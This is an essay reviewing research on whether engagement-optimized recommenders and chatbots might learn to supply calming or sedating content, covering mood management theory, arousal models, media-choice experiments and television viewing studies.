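# Engagement Optimization Through Calming and Mood Regulation

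## Engagement, arousal and calm

Suppose two people each spend an hour on the same video app in the evening. One trades insults with a stranger under a political clip and goes to bed angry. The other watches a potter at the wheel, a train crossing Norway and rain falling on a tent, and can hardly stay awake by the end. A log of viewing time would show sixty minutes for both.

Engagement optimization is the practice of adjusting a system so that people use it more. Most public criticism of it concerns anger, on the theory that a system built to maximize use will learn to provoke people. But if calm also keeps people in the app, a system trained on use may learn to supply calm. That calm could be rest, which leaves people fit for the next day, or a dulling that leaves them less alert and less inclined to act. There is little direct evidence on this, partly because "engagement", "arousal" and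 "calm" each cover several things that turn out to be distinct when measured.

### What the systems count

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting what that person will do with each one. Social media feeds and Netflix's film suggestions both come from recommenders. A companion model is a chatbot that people use for company or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. This includes a general-purpose assistant when someone talks to it about a bad day.

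Both kinds of system need a number to train on. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. He explains that platforms settle for it because their larger goals are hard to train on. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who come back next month, but neither goal helps an algorithm decide which of two videos to show someone now. A click, or the lack of one, can be recorded immediately for every item. Engagement is therefore a stand-in for what the company wants. The term means measured use, and it is vague unless the writer specifies which use.

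Platforms differ considerably in which measures of engagement they optimize. According to Narayanan, who relies on public sources and gives only each platform's main target, Facebook ranked posts by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time, after dropping click-through rate in 2012 because it had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. TikTok combined likes, comments and play time, and treated watching to the end as a strong signal. X released the code of its main feed on January 20, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which lists fifteen actions that the model in that code predicts. Eleven count as signs of interest, including likes, replies, reposts, video views, new follows and dwell time (how long a person lingers on a post). The other four are signs of dislike, namely "not interested", blocks, mutes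 and reports.

Dwell time is a notable entry. Twitter's earlier code release apparently did not use it, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the omission because ranking on pauses rewards material that people gawk at but would never share. Dwell time also matters for restful viewing. Someone half asleep in front of a rain video for an hour writes no comments and presses no buttons, so a score based on likes and replies barely counts that hour, while a score based on watch time or dwell time counts all of it. This follows from the definitions alone and does not show how much restful viewing there is.

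Chatbot developers measure engagement by counting messages, conversation length and return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform, optimized for engagement. The company trained a reward model on signals from users' interactions and used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. An earlier paper, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes training bots with several rewards, including the number of turns in a conversation, the number of words in the user's answers, and laughter, detected from strings such as "ha" and "lol". The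 bots trained on laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others. This result concerns cheerfulness rather than calm, but it shows that a reward based only on users' behaviour can determine a chatbot's emotional tone.

### Two axes of feeling

Psychologists have a standard map of feelings that can show how far cheerful is from calming. The horizontal axis is valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, and the vertical axis is arousal, or how activated or intense it is, from drowsy to agitated. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that words for feelings fall in a circle around these two axes. He had 36 undergraduates sort 28 feeling words into eight categories, then arrange the categories around a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten of the students produced exactly the order he had predicted. Russell then worked out an angle for each word,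 with pleasure at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°.

Anger is unpleasant and activated, and it sits near the top of the circle. Of the 36 students, 21 put "angry" under arousal and only 5 under distress. "Joy" was not on the list, but the related words "delighted" (24.9°) and "excited" (48.6°) are pleasant and activated. "Sad" was at 207.5°, which is very unpleasant and slightly below the midpoint of arousal. Boredom is also unpleasant but lower in arousal, and most students put it under either sleepiness (17) or depression (14). Calm is pleasant and low in arousal, and 29 students put it under contentment.

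Boredom and calm are similar in arousal but differ sharply in valence, or how pleasant they feel. Calm and delight are both pleasant but differ in arousal, so any measure that scores feelings only as positive or negative will not distinguish a calming rain video from a good joke.

The map doesn't show how long feelings last or what caused them, and both matter for media use. Psychologists usually distinguish emotions from moods by duration and cause. Beedie, Terry and Lane (2005), in *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, asked 106 people outside the field how the two differ and compared the answers with 65 academic works. The lay respondents most often named cause (65%), followed by duration (40%), while duration was the most common distinction in the academic works (62%). An emotion, then, is a fairly short reaction to an identifiable event, and a mood is a longer, milder state whose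 cause is hard to identify. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (2026), a review of work on performance under pressure, gives the example of an athlete who is irritable for days from accumulated fatigue (a mood) and also furious at an official's decision (an emotion), and the two may feel equally intense.

Emotions and moods also differ in a way that affects what a platform can record. Emotions such as anger prompt a particular action, while moods don't push people toward any one action. The encyclopedia article *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* reports that the psychologist Nico Frijda considered this lack of direction the defining property of moods. An angry user can post a reply to whoever caused the anger, but a restful viewer, who perhaps arrived tired and vaguely worried, has no one to respond to, so the mood shows up in the data, if at all,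 as time spent.

### Tense and energetic arousal

A single arousal axis is seriously limited for this question because it treats "less aroused" as one direction, whereas a person can become less tense, less energetic, or both. Robert Thayer, whose work centred on this distinction, replaced the old continuum from excitement to sleep with two dimensions in *Toward a Psychological Theory of Multidimensional Activation (Arousal)* (1978). In his later terms, energetic arousal runs from vigour and alertness down to tiredness, and tense arousal runs from tension, anxiety or fear down to placidity.

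Thayer's evidence came mostly from a checklist on which people rated how well adjectives such as "peppy", "drowsy", "jittery" and "placid" described them at that moment. In one experiment, he and a colleague created three levels of anxiety. At the highest level, people were the most tense but reported less energy and more tiredness, whereas the old view predicted that they would be the most energetic. In a small unpublished study, eight women rated themselves on depressed and ordinary days, and on the depressed days they were always both tense and tired. The two dimensions also respond to different activities. Exercise mainly changes energy, and meditation has its strongest effect on placidity.

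More recent work supports distinguishing relaxation from sleepiness. Steghaus and Poth (2024), in *Feeling tired versus feeling relaxed*, pooled experiments that had used one questionnaire to measure both states. Before any intervention, sleepiness and general relaxation had a correlation of −.27, whereas a positive correlation would be expected if they were simply two names for low arousal. After the interventions, the correlation weakened to −.10 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not settle whether relaxing exercises make some people both calm and sleepy, because the pooled data mix breathing exercises with stressful tests and dull vigilance tasks.

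Olfermann, Reinhard and colleagues (2026), in *Physical activity and mood in daily life*, followed 65 adolescents and young adults with motion sensors and phone diaries for one week in each of three years. When participants had moved more in the preceding hour, they reported more energetic arousal (a coefficient of 4.88 on a 100-point scale) and less calmness (−1.86). A combined arousal score would have correctly risen, but it would have hidden that most of the rise was in energy.

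Thayer's dimensions fit onto Russell's map as its diagonals. As *Acute Effects of a Single Bout of Walking on Affective Responses* describes the checklist, energetic arousal runs from pleasant and activated to unpleasant and deactivated, and tense arousal from unpleasant and activated to pleasant and deactivated. If the diagonals lie at exactly 45°, and V and A stand for valence and arousal on equal scales, then

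energetic arousal = (A + V) / √2  
tense arousal = (A − V) / √2

Suppose an hour of video lowers a viewer's arousal by 2 points. If valence stays the same, tension and energy both fall by about 1.4. If valence also rises by 2 points, tension falls by about 2.8 and energy does not change. In this simple geometry, calming leaves energy intact only if valence rises at least as much as arousal falls. People do not follow this geometry exactly. Thayer held that tension and energy rise together at moderate levels but move in opposite directions at high ones, and that extreme tiredness, and perhaps extreme placidity, slows the whole body down. Researchers who want to distinguish lower tension from lower energy should ask viewers about each directly.

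Crossing the two dimensions gives four states, for which Steghaus and Poth supply names and everyday examples:

| | High tense arousal | Low tense arousal |
|---|---|---|
| **High energetic arousal** | Challenge: an important exam, public speaking | Enjoyment: a hobby, a game |
| **Low energetic arousal** | Anxiousness: an overwhelming situation | Passivity: apathy, indifference |

Thayer (1996), in *Biorhythms and blues*, called the upper-right cell "calm-energy", which he thought was the best mood, and the lower-left cell "tense-tiredness", which he thought was the worst.

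Soothing means lowering a person's tense arousal, a move from the left column to the right. Sedation is soothing that also lowers energetic arousal, or action on the cause of the distress, even after use ends. The reduction must outlast use because nearly everyone is inactive while watching a video. The definition includes action because someone worried about an unpaid bill may watch until the worry fades, get up with as much energy as before, and still not pay the bill.

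"Sedation" here is a working definition, not a diagnosis. It does not imply a disorder, a drug-like effect or harm, and it has no threshold above which a user counts as sedated. A person who plays rain sounds to fall asleep meets the definition and has got what they wanted. Ending up in the "passivity" cell does not prove that the app lowered a viewer's energy, since someone who arrived tense and exhausted can end up there without losing any. Thayer notes that energy falls in the last part of the waking day anyway, so a drop between nine and ten in the evening means little unless we know how far energy would have dropped without the video.

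### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of calming media tend to conflate three claims: that people seek calming content, that systems learn to supply it, and that the result harms people. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

The claim that people seek calm is about users, and it predates recommender systems. Dolf Zillmann's mood management theory, which developed around television, holds that people use media to shorten bad moods and prolong good ones. To test whether people seek calm, a researcher has to know a person's mood before the choice and then let the person choose from a menu that no algorithm has arranged. Even strong evidence that people seek calm would not show what a recommender has learned, because a viewer who searches for "rain sounds" every night would get them even from a system never trained on user behavior.

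The claim that systems learn to supply calm describes a drift toward soothing, meaning a rise over time in calming output that is caused by optimization for use and not explained by changes in users' moods or in the available content. A feed may grow calmer in a month without any change to its ranking rule, because its users are under strain and look for relief or because video makers have uploaded more train journeys. Narayanan warns against blaming a platform's faults on the algorithm alone or on human nature alone, since in his view they usually result from the two interacting. He is surely right, and this interaction makes the drift harder to test for. Users' choices become the system's training data, and the system's output shapes their next choices, so a record of rising calm cannot by itself show where the rise began. Comparing a version of the system trained on use with one trained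 on something else, with similar users and the same stock of content, would show this.

The claim that the result harms people is about their energy afterwards and whether they do the things they meant to do. Thayer and his colleagues collected ratings of the ways people try to repair a bad mood, and watching television was rated less effective than exercise. Thayer also observed that many habits persist because they improve mood at once, even if only briefly. Both findings help to explain why someone might return every night to a remedy that does little lasting good, but neither shows harm. Television could be less effective than exercise and still better than nothing, and the comparison doesn't show whether the viewer would have slept worse without the rain video, or got up and paid the bill.

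## How people choose media to change their mood

Zillmann, a communication researcher, set out mood management theory in 1988. It describes media use as one of the ways people rearrange their surroundings to feel better, and explains how a quick but weak remedy for a bad mood could become a habit. People can easily choose a different film, song or television programme, so researchers have mostly tested the theory on those.

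### Four predictions and a learning process

The theory makes four predictions about people in a bad mood. They should choose material that is more pleasant than they feel. They should also choose material that brings their arousal back toward the middle, so bored people pick something exciting and stressed people pick something calming (excitatory homeostasis). They should prefer absorbing material, because following a plot leaves less attention for brooding. Finally, they should avoid material that resembles whatever upset them. *Task demand and mood repair* (Bowman and Tamborini, 2012) gives the example of someone who has just had a row at home. A violent boxing match would be close to that person's mood, while a romantic comedy would be far from it.

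In Zillmann's theory, only excitatory homeostasis predicts that people will seek calm, and only when they are already overstimulated. The theory's predictions can also conflict. A rain video is pleasant, quiet and remote from most people's troubles, but it takes up little attention, so a worried person can keep worrying while watching it. A thriller would interrupt the worry but raise arousal. The theory doesn't specify how much each consideration counts, so we can't use it to predict which of the two a tense person will pick.

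According to *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, Zillmann thought people learn which media improve their mood without reasoning it out. They start by trying things more or less at random. If something happens to relieve a bad mood, the relief leaves a trace in memory that makes them more likely to seek the same thing in their next bad mood. After enough repetitions, they develop a preference specific to that mood. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that an action becomes more frequent because it removed something unpleasant. A man who comes home tense and happens to relax in front of a cookery programme may be watching cookery every weeknight a few months later, and may believe he watches because he is interested in food.

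Women turned to comedy more in the days before and during menstruation than at other times in the cycle, apparently without knowing it. This is some evidence that people can make these choices without being aware of it, but it doesn't show that remembered relief caused them.

Schramm and Wirth (2008), in *A case for an integrative view on affect regulation through media usage*, object that automatic regulation would serve people badly. Moods carry information about how life is going, and someone who repairs a bad mood without noticing it has no reason to look for the cause, so the improvement will be brief. They therefore want the theory to give conscious regulation a larger role. I doubt that this counts against Zillmann's mechanism, because conditioning can easily produce unhelpful habits, such as turning on the television whenever an unpaid bill comes to mind.

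### Bored viewers and stressed viewers

Jennings Bryant and Zillmann published the best-known test of excitatory homeostasis in 1984. They made undergraduates bored or stressed, then let each watch television in private. The students did not know that the experimenters had chosen only exciting or calming programmes and were recording how long each student watched each kind. According to Bowman and Tamborini, the exciting programmes included football highlights, an action-adventure show and a game show, and the calming ones included a travel documentary, an orchestra concert and a nature programme. The bored students preferred the exciting programmes, as predicted.

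Accounts differ on what the stressed students, the group that matters most here, chose to watch. *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* reports that they preferred the calming programmes, as do Bowman and Tamborini. But Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally modeling mood management theory*, write that the same experiment found no difference in how exciting stressed and relaxed participants' chosen programmes were. By some accounts, the stressed students divided their time about equally between calming and exciting programmes.

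These versions are partly compatible. Stressed students may have watched more calming television than bored students did, but no more calming television than exciting television. Schramm and Wirth point out that results in this field often support the theory only in this relative sense. In a 2002 music experiment by Knobloch and Zillmann, for example, people in a bad mood chose more happy songs than sad ones, as the theory predicts, but people in a good mood chose more sad songs than happy ones. If the 1984 result is also relative, stressed people find calming television more attractive than bored people do, but most of them may still want to watch something else.

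Rena Repetti's 1989 study followed air-traffic controllers, whose stress varies sharply from day to day, so the same person could be observed after both normal and punishing shifts. According to *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, controllers who had had a very stressful day invariably tried to watch television to calm down. The evening went fairly peacefully when their families let them, but friction tended to grow into serious conflict when circumstances prevented it. This makes television look like useful rest, but Repetti did not decide which controllers got their quiet hour, and the families that interrupted may have been quarrelling already. People can also calm down without choosing calming programs, since a controller could have unwound in front of a football match. In a 1996 survey by Daniel Anderson and colleagues, families under high stress watched more comedy and less news, and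 comedy is pleasant but not especially quiet.

A later study, *In the Mood to Game*, gave stressed people a choice between doing very little and doing something absorbing. First, 64 students practised three versions of a flight simulator for five minutes each. In the easiest, an autopilot flew the plane to the runway while the player watched. In the middle version the player controlled speed and direction, and in the hardest the player controlled everything, including the landing gear and brakes. The students then spent 20 minutes either threading metal washers onto a string, which bored them, or attempting logic puzzles that were too hard for them while an experimenter pressed them to do better, which stressed them. When offered another flight, 32 students chose the middle version, 25 the hardest and 7 the autopilot. Only one of the 33 stressed students chose the autopilot.

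This fits the prediction about absorption much better than the prediction about calm. Stressed students who chose the middle version rated their mood 3.00 points higher afterwards on a nine-point scale, and those who chose full control rated it 3.39 points higher, although these groups were small. An earlier experiment by Bowman and Tamborini assigned 172 students to versions of the same game. Mood improved most at moderate demand and somewhat less at the highest demand.

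There are two reasons for caution. The puzzles made students feel much worse but did not reliably raise their arousal (p = .08), so the students may have had little excess arousal to reduce. Watching an autopilot land a plane may also simply be dull, which would make it a poor substitute for a concert or a nature film. Even so, people under stress may want something absorbing more than something quiet, and a study that offers only exciting and calming programmes cannot show which they want.

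### Reasons to keep a bad mood

One of the earliest experiments fit poorly with the idea that people in bad moods seek pleasant material. In *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare* (1980), Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff put people into a bad, neutral or good mood and gave them ten minutes to watch a situation comedy, a game show, an action drama or nothing. People in a bad mood watched less comedy than people in a neutral one. Bowman and Tamborini attribute this to the kind of humour on offer. The experimenters had provoked these participants, who, on this reading, avoided comedies with hostile jokes because they cared more about escaping reminders of the insult than about being amused.

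In a study by Gibson, Aust and Zillmann, people who had lost a lover said they preferred sad love songs to happy ones, while people with a recent romantic success said the opposite. Zillmann argued that people who have been left find comfort in shared misery and are irritated by other people's happiness. Schramm's research suggests that sad people also sometimes want to intensify their sadness to work through the problem behind it.

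Lonely people were also an exception to the rule. Mares and Cantor (1992) asked elderly viewers how much they would like to see documentaries about old people. Lonely viewers favoured programmes about unhappy, lonely people, while more contented viewers favoured programmes about happy, successful people. The lonely viewers may have hoped to learn how others cope. Zillmann accepted that usefulness often outweighs pleasure in news and educational material, and regarded mood management mainly as a theory of entertainment.

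Anger is the clearest exception, because O'Neal and Taylor (1989) varied whether people had a reason to stay angry. They provoked a group of men and led some of them to expect a chance to retaliate soon. Those men were strongly interested in violent programmes, while equally angry men who expected no such chance showed little interest in violence and more interest in comedy.

The men in the second group, who could do nothing about the man who had insulted them, turned to comedy. This matters for the question of sedation, which includes doing less as well as having less energy. If the pattern holds more widely, people seek relief most when they see no way to act on the cause of their distress. A researcher might then find that heavy users of soothing media do less about their problems and conclude that the media made them passive, when a sense of helplessness had caused both the media use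 and the inaction.

Zillmann explained such cases by lengthening the time frame. On this view, a man who stays angry for an hour is still pursuing pleasure, in the form of revenge. Knobloch (2003), in *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication*, thinks this does the theory more harm than good, because almost any purposeful behaviour can count as seeking pleasure eventually. Schramm and Wirth agree that a theory of delayed pleasure is very hard to refute.

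### Fitting a mood to the next task

Silvia Knobloch, who later published as Knobloch-Westerwick, proposed that people adjust their mood to what they expect to do next. When nothing is required of them, they improve it freely. Before an exam or a difficult letter, they may prefer to be composed, even if a comedy would feel better. In one of her examples, someone who is bored but about to go to bed picks a calming romance over a thriller. Excitatory homeostasis predicts that a bored person would pick the thriller. If Knobloch is right, much calming media use in the evening involves no distress, and people choose it because they are about to sleep.

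In her experiment, 64 students played a memory game on a computer. She presented it to some as a game, with cartoon characters and triumphant sounds, and to others as a task, with grey symbols and monotonous sounds. She also varied the pace, showing each card for either one second or eight. All the students believed they would soon have to play a longer round. While they waited seven minutes for it, they could choose from eight pop songs, four energetic and joyful and four slow and sad. A bar on the screen showed how much of the wait remained, and the software recorded what they played.

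Over the whole seven minutes, the groups did not differ in how long they played the upbeat songs, contrary to the simple form of mood management theory. Knobloch learned more from the minute-by-minute record. In the first minute, students who had done the dull task played upbeat music for 43 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds for those who had played a game. They spent about two thirds of the first three minutes on upbeat music, but about one third of the following three, as the next task approached.

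Most of the students (61%) listened to four songs or fewer, so they probably hadn't run out of upbeat songs they liked. Knobloch also argues that their bad moods hadn't just worn off, because in the 2002 music experiment, where no task was coming, the differences between moods lasted the full seven minutes. Her predictions did only moderately well. Students waiting for a slow task unexpectedly returned to upbeat music at the end, and those waiting for a slow game didn't turn to livelier songs, although she had predicted they would. Still, the early burst of upbeat music suggests that people may repair a mood for a minute or two and then choose for other reasons, in which case total viewing time would hide the repair.

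People can also prepare for the same situation in different ways. Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter (2006), in *Mood Adjustment to Social Situations Through Mass Media Use*, gave 86 students a sham test of their ability to read emotions, then sent them insulting feedback that appeared to come from a supervisor. The harsher version called their results "worthless". Half of the students expected to evaluate the supervisor later, which gave them a chance for revenge. All of them then browsed an online news magazine containing six positive and six negative stories. Among those who expected to retaliate, women spent more time on positive news and men more on negative news. Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter think the women were calming themselves before a situation in which aggression is less acceptable for them, while the men were staying angry in preparation. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference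 between the sexes, because each of the eight groups had only 9 to 13 people. But the women's behaviour suggests that people can use calming media to compose themselves for an encounter they still intend to have, which is different from rest or sedation.

### Estimating the weights

Most of these experiments compare a few dozen people's choices across conditions. Gong and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical model of quick choices between two options, to estimate how much pleasantness and arousal each influence people's choices.

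The model treats a decision as gathering evidence, represented by a point that starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each option. The point moves in small, noisy steps, and the first boundary it reaches determines the person's choice. Its average speed and direction is the drift rate, *v*. A strong preference produces a high drift rate, so choices are fast and consistent. With no preference, the drift rate is zero, so choices are slow and close to random. Boundaries that are further apart represent a more cautious decision, and a starting point nearer to one boundary represents a bias that exists before the person has considered the options. Fitting the model to both choices and response times gives estimates of the drift rate, the distance between the boundaries and the starting point.

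Gong and colleagues connected the model to mood management theory through the subjective value (SV) of each film:

SV = (W_arousal × Arousal) + (W_valence × Valence)

v = SV(film A) − SV(film B)

Each W is the weight a person gives to that quality. Under mood management theory, people in a bad mood should give valence a positive weight, which makes pleasant films more valuable to them. The arousal weight should be positive for understimulated people and negative for overstimulated ones.

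The researchers summarized film plots in single sentences, kept 56 that varied in pleasantness and arousal, and checked those labels against ratings from 164 people. Participants read and rated eight summaries, then made 20 rapid choices between pairs of them, and repeated this for seven rounds. In the second and third experiments, they also looked at pictures before each set of choices, which put them in a pleasant or unpleasant mood of high or low arousal. A negative number in the valence column below means people leaned toward the less pleasant film.

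| Experiment | Participants | Drift toward the more pleasant film | Drift toward the more arousing film | Did mood alter the drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 students | −0.162 | 0.014 (not distinguishable from zero) | No |
| 2 | 127 students | −0.129 | 0.046 | A bad mood strengthened the preference for unpleasant films |
| 3, planned analysis | 301 US adults | −0.024 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.002 (not distinguishable from zero) | No |

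In the second experiment, students in a bad mood had a drift of −0.124 and students in a good mood had a drift of −0.058, the reverse of what Zillmann's theory predicts. Students whom the pictures had left in a low-arousal mood leaned toward arousing films (0.048), which fits excitatory homeostasis, but so did students left in a high-arousal mood (0.057), which contradicts it.

Drift rates are easier to interpret as percentages. In the standard model, with the noise set to 1 and no starting bias, the chance of choosing the more pleasant film is 1 / (1 + e^(−va)), where *v* is the drift rate and *a* is the distance between the boundaries. If *a* is 2, which I assume only for illustration, a drift rate of −0.162 gives a chance of about 42%. The average student in the first experiment would then have a mild preference for the less pleasant film, choosing it about 58% of the time.

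The third experiment recruited adults who roughly matched the US population, and its planned test didn't reproduce the preference for negative, high-arousal films. Gong and colleagues suspected that age was responsible and added it to the model. The estimate for valence was then −0.400, increasing by 0.008 for each unit of age. They conclude that people generally prefer negative, high-arousal films and that older adults reverse the preference. I think the first conclusion is too broad. If age is in years, as the size of the numbers suggests, −0.400 is the estimate for someone aged zero. The estimate is about −0.24 for a 20-year-old and reaches zero at about 50. The estimate for arousal (0.150, falling by 0.003 a year) also reaches zero at around 50, though rounding makes this rough. The third experiment therefore supports a preference for negative, high-arousal films among younger adults,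 but roughly no preference on average across all ages.

Richard Huskey, one of the researchers, said in a UC Davis statement that people in a bad mood sometimes "use media to amplify that mood". This claim depends on the second of the three experiments, which had 127 students. The first found no relation between mood and preference, and the planned analysis of the third found no clear effect of mood on valence preference.

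The one sign of calm-seeking was that, in the model that included age, people in a high-arousal mood started each decision closer to the less arousing film. The effect was small (−0.025) and the researchers had not predicted it, but its direction fits excitatory homeostasis.

### From a quick choice to an evening's viewing

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a poor imitation of real media use. The most serious gap for Zillmann's theory is that participants never watched anything. His learning process depends on feeling relief, which people don't get from choosing a sentence about a film. Participants could rely only on their memories of similar films, and the experimenters showed them new pictures before each round to renew their mood.

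A summary may also be more or less pleasant than the film it describes. People may expect a film about a murder to be an enjoyable thriller and one about a happy family to be dull, so those who chose the murder might have chosen the film they thought they would enjoy more. They might also have expected it to be more absorbing, which would be consistent with the theory, but Gong and colleagues did not test absorption or distance from the cause of the mood. They also did not offer anything like a rain video, since even the least arousing option was a film with a plot.

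Even with these limits, the results count somewhat against the theory. The pictures did change people's moods, and a bad mood should then have shifted choices at least slightly toward pleasant films, even hypothetical ones. The drift rates didn't show this in any of the three experiments. The results also agree with some other research, including a 2007 study by Strizhakova and Krcmar in which nervous people preferred horror films and sad people preferred crime dramas.

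I think the experiments are good evidence of how people first react to a menu of titles, which is much closer to what they click on than to how long they watch. Someone may click on a title about a murder, give up after ten minutes and fall asleep to one about a potter. Zillmann and Gong would each be right about part of that evening. To measure what happens after the first click, a study has to let people watch, stop and switch, as Bryant and Zillmann's did.

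### Newer tests

Kee, Gong and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to news instead of film summaries in *Negatively Valenced and High-Arousal News Headlines Drive Preferential Evidence Accumulation*. As the title indicates, they found the same pull toward negative and arousing material. This is less of a problem for Zillmann than the film result, since he never expected pleasure to govern the choice of news. *How Online Browsing Shapes* reports on four studies of ordinary web browsing, in which people chose pages for themselves. People already in a bad mood were more likely to browse negative content, which was in turn linked to worse mood, a cycle of distress rather than soothing.

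Results with video fit better with the idea that people like pleasant media. In *Mood repair following eudaimonic media selection* (2025), an experiment with 178 people, participants were more likely to choose videos made for enjoyment than videos meant to be meaningful or uplifting. They did so in both good and bad moods, so the result shows a general preference for enjoyable videos and gives little support to the claim that bad moods cause it. Both kinds of video improved people's moods by similar amounts.

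The most direct test in daily life is *Revisiting the Digital Jukebox in Daily Life*, in which Ernst and colleagues followed 144 Spotify listeners for two weeks. They asked listeners at moments during the day how they felt and what they were doing (a method called experience sampling), and matched 6,864 of these surveys to logs of the songs each person had played. They had registered their predictions in advance, and the data largely failed to support mood management theory. The patterns were the same whether listeners had picked the music themselves or an algorithm had personalised it. This is stronger evidence about everyday behaviour than any of the laboratory studies, because the listeners were using their own accounts in their own time. However, the study covers only music, which many people play while doing something else, and two weeks of averaged listening could miss a mood repair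 that is over in a minute, as it was in Knobloch's study.

Mood may also be too brief a state to study. *Using the Drift Diffusion Model to Examine Relationships Between Mental Health*, a 2026 preprint from Gong and Huskey's line of research, relates film choices to longer-lasting symptoms. It again found an overall preference for negative entertainment, and a stronger one among lonelier people. But people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety preferred less arousing media than healthy people did. Excitatory homeostasis would predict this for anxious people, who have a lasting reason to want calm. Depression fits the theory less well, because it often brings low energy, and the theory predicts that understimulated people will seek excitement. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that symptoms caused the preference or that less arousing films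 gave these viewers any relief.

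## What happens after the relief

The learning process Zillmann describes ends with the relief people feel while watching television. Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi also studied what happens afterward, by collecting reports of people's moods before, during and after viewing. They found that television relaxes people quickly, but that the relaxation ends when they stop watching, while a feeling of passivity continues.

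### What the beepers recorded

*Television Addiction* (Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi, 2002) explains that participants carried a beeper for a week. It went off at random six to eight times a day, and each time participants wrote down what they were doing and how they felt, so they did not have to recall a whole evening or guess how television affected them. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *TV* (1990), reports that the project covered 1,200 people aged 10 to 82, in nine studies over 13 years. The beeper method was an early form of the experience sampling that Ernst and colleagues later used with Spotify listeners.

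People reported lower moods before evenings of heavy viewing than before evenings of light viewing, and Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi concluded that feeling low is one predictor of watching more. People felt relaxed and passive once the television was on, but as they kept watching, they became drowsier and more bored, found it harder to concentrate and found the programmes less satisfying.

When people stopped watching television, they no longer felt relaxed but remained passive and less alert. They often said that television had drained their energy and left them less able to concentrate than before. They rarely said this about reading. Sports and hobbies improved people's moods, while television left them about the same or worse.

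In Thayer's terms, the viewer's tense arousal falls during the programme and rises again afterwards, while energetic arousal falls and stays down. Someone who sat down tense but reasonably alert would get up tense and tired, the combination Thayer considered the worst mood. This reading is approximate, because feeling passive is not quite the same as lacking energy. In their 2002 article, Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi write only that the relaxation ends, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that people were less relaxed after viewing than before it. If the newspaper is right, television leaves people slightly worse off rather than only pausing their tension.

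Kuykendall, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Choices and Employee Well-Being*, measured energy and tension separately, but only during the activity. They asked 538 full-time workers in the United States to rate their feelings during each episode of the previous day. They compared each person's ratings for watching television with their ratings for other leisure. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides each difference by the spread of the ratings (0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large).

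| Activity compared with television | More energetic, alert and vigorous | More anxious, jittery and nervous | Less bored, tired and dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 1.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Socializing | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Reading, games and similar | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Creative activity | 0.79 | no clear difference | 0.39 |
| Cultural events | 0.89 | no clear difference | 0.37 |

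People were a little less anxious while watching television than during some other activities, but much less energetic. The energy gap with exercise is unsurprising. Reading and games are a fairer comparison because people usually do them sitting down, and the gap with those was much smaller but still present.

### Why stopping feels worse than continuing

Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi attribute long viewing to a process in which "viewing begets more viewing." A tense person turns on the television and relaxes within moments. Because the relief comes so quickly, the person learns to associate viewing with rest. The relief lasts as long as the viewing does, which strengthens the association. When the television goes off, the stress and brooding return, so the person learns that stopping feels bad. Eventually, a vague expectation of feeling worse is enough to keep the person watching.

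The relief has been compared to the effect of tranquilizers. A drug that leaves the body quickly is more likely to cause dependence than one that leaves slowly, because the user notices it wearing off.

This could work even when the programmes are poor. Suppose a woman's tension is 6 out of 10 when she sits down, falls to 3 while she watches and returns to 6 when she stops. At any point in the evening, she will be three points less tense if she watches for ten more minutes than if she stops. She can lose much of her enjoyment before that loss outweighs the relief. Her energy also falls, so phoning a friend or dealing with a bill looks like more effort at ten o'clock than at eight. In *Tune In, Zone Out*, Kubey told Education Week that this inertia makes it "more and more difficult to get up and do something active."

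This would explain why people watch longer than they planned while enjoying it less. In the beeper studies, people who consistently watched more than four hours of television a day tended to enjoy it less than those who watched under two. The heavy viewers were also more anxious and less happy when they had nothing particular to do, especially when they were alone. In *Dependence on Media*, Kubey suspects a vicious circle in which people who always fill empty time with television get out of practice at being alone, so empty time becomes harder to bear.

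The sequence is still partly an inference. People beeped at random moments report how they feel, but those reports don't capture the decision to watch another episode or how they expected to feel if they didn't. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi write only that this expectation "may be a significant factor."

Recent experiments also give some reason to doubt the comparison with drugs. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) used effort-based tasks to measure how much people wanted TikTok, and separately measured how much they liked it. One experiment compared TikTok with Netflix (95 people), and another compared ordinary TikTok with a less rewarding version (235 people). Some theories of addiction predict that wanting grows out of proportion to liking. Wanting did exceed liking for TikTok, but this was because liking was unusually low, and the gap was no larger among people who considered themselves addicted.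 This counts against the idea that heavy users develop a powerful craving. It is weaker evidence against Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's explanation, which requires only that stopping feel worse than continuing.

### Gambling machines and scrolling

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied people who play gambling machines in Las Vegas. Many played less to win than to stay in "the machine zone", a numbed state in which they lose awareness of everything else. *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (Baughan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarizes her comparison of the zone with flow, Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a challenging activity. Gamblers experience the two as nearly identical, except that the zone leaves them depleted.

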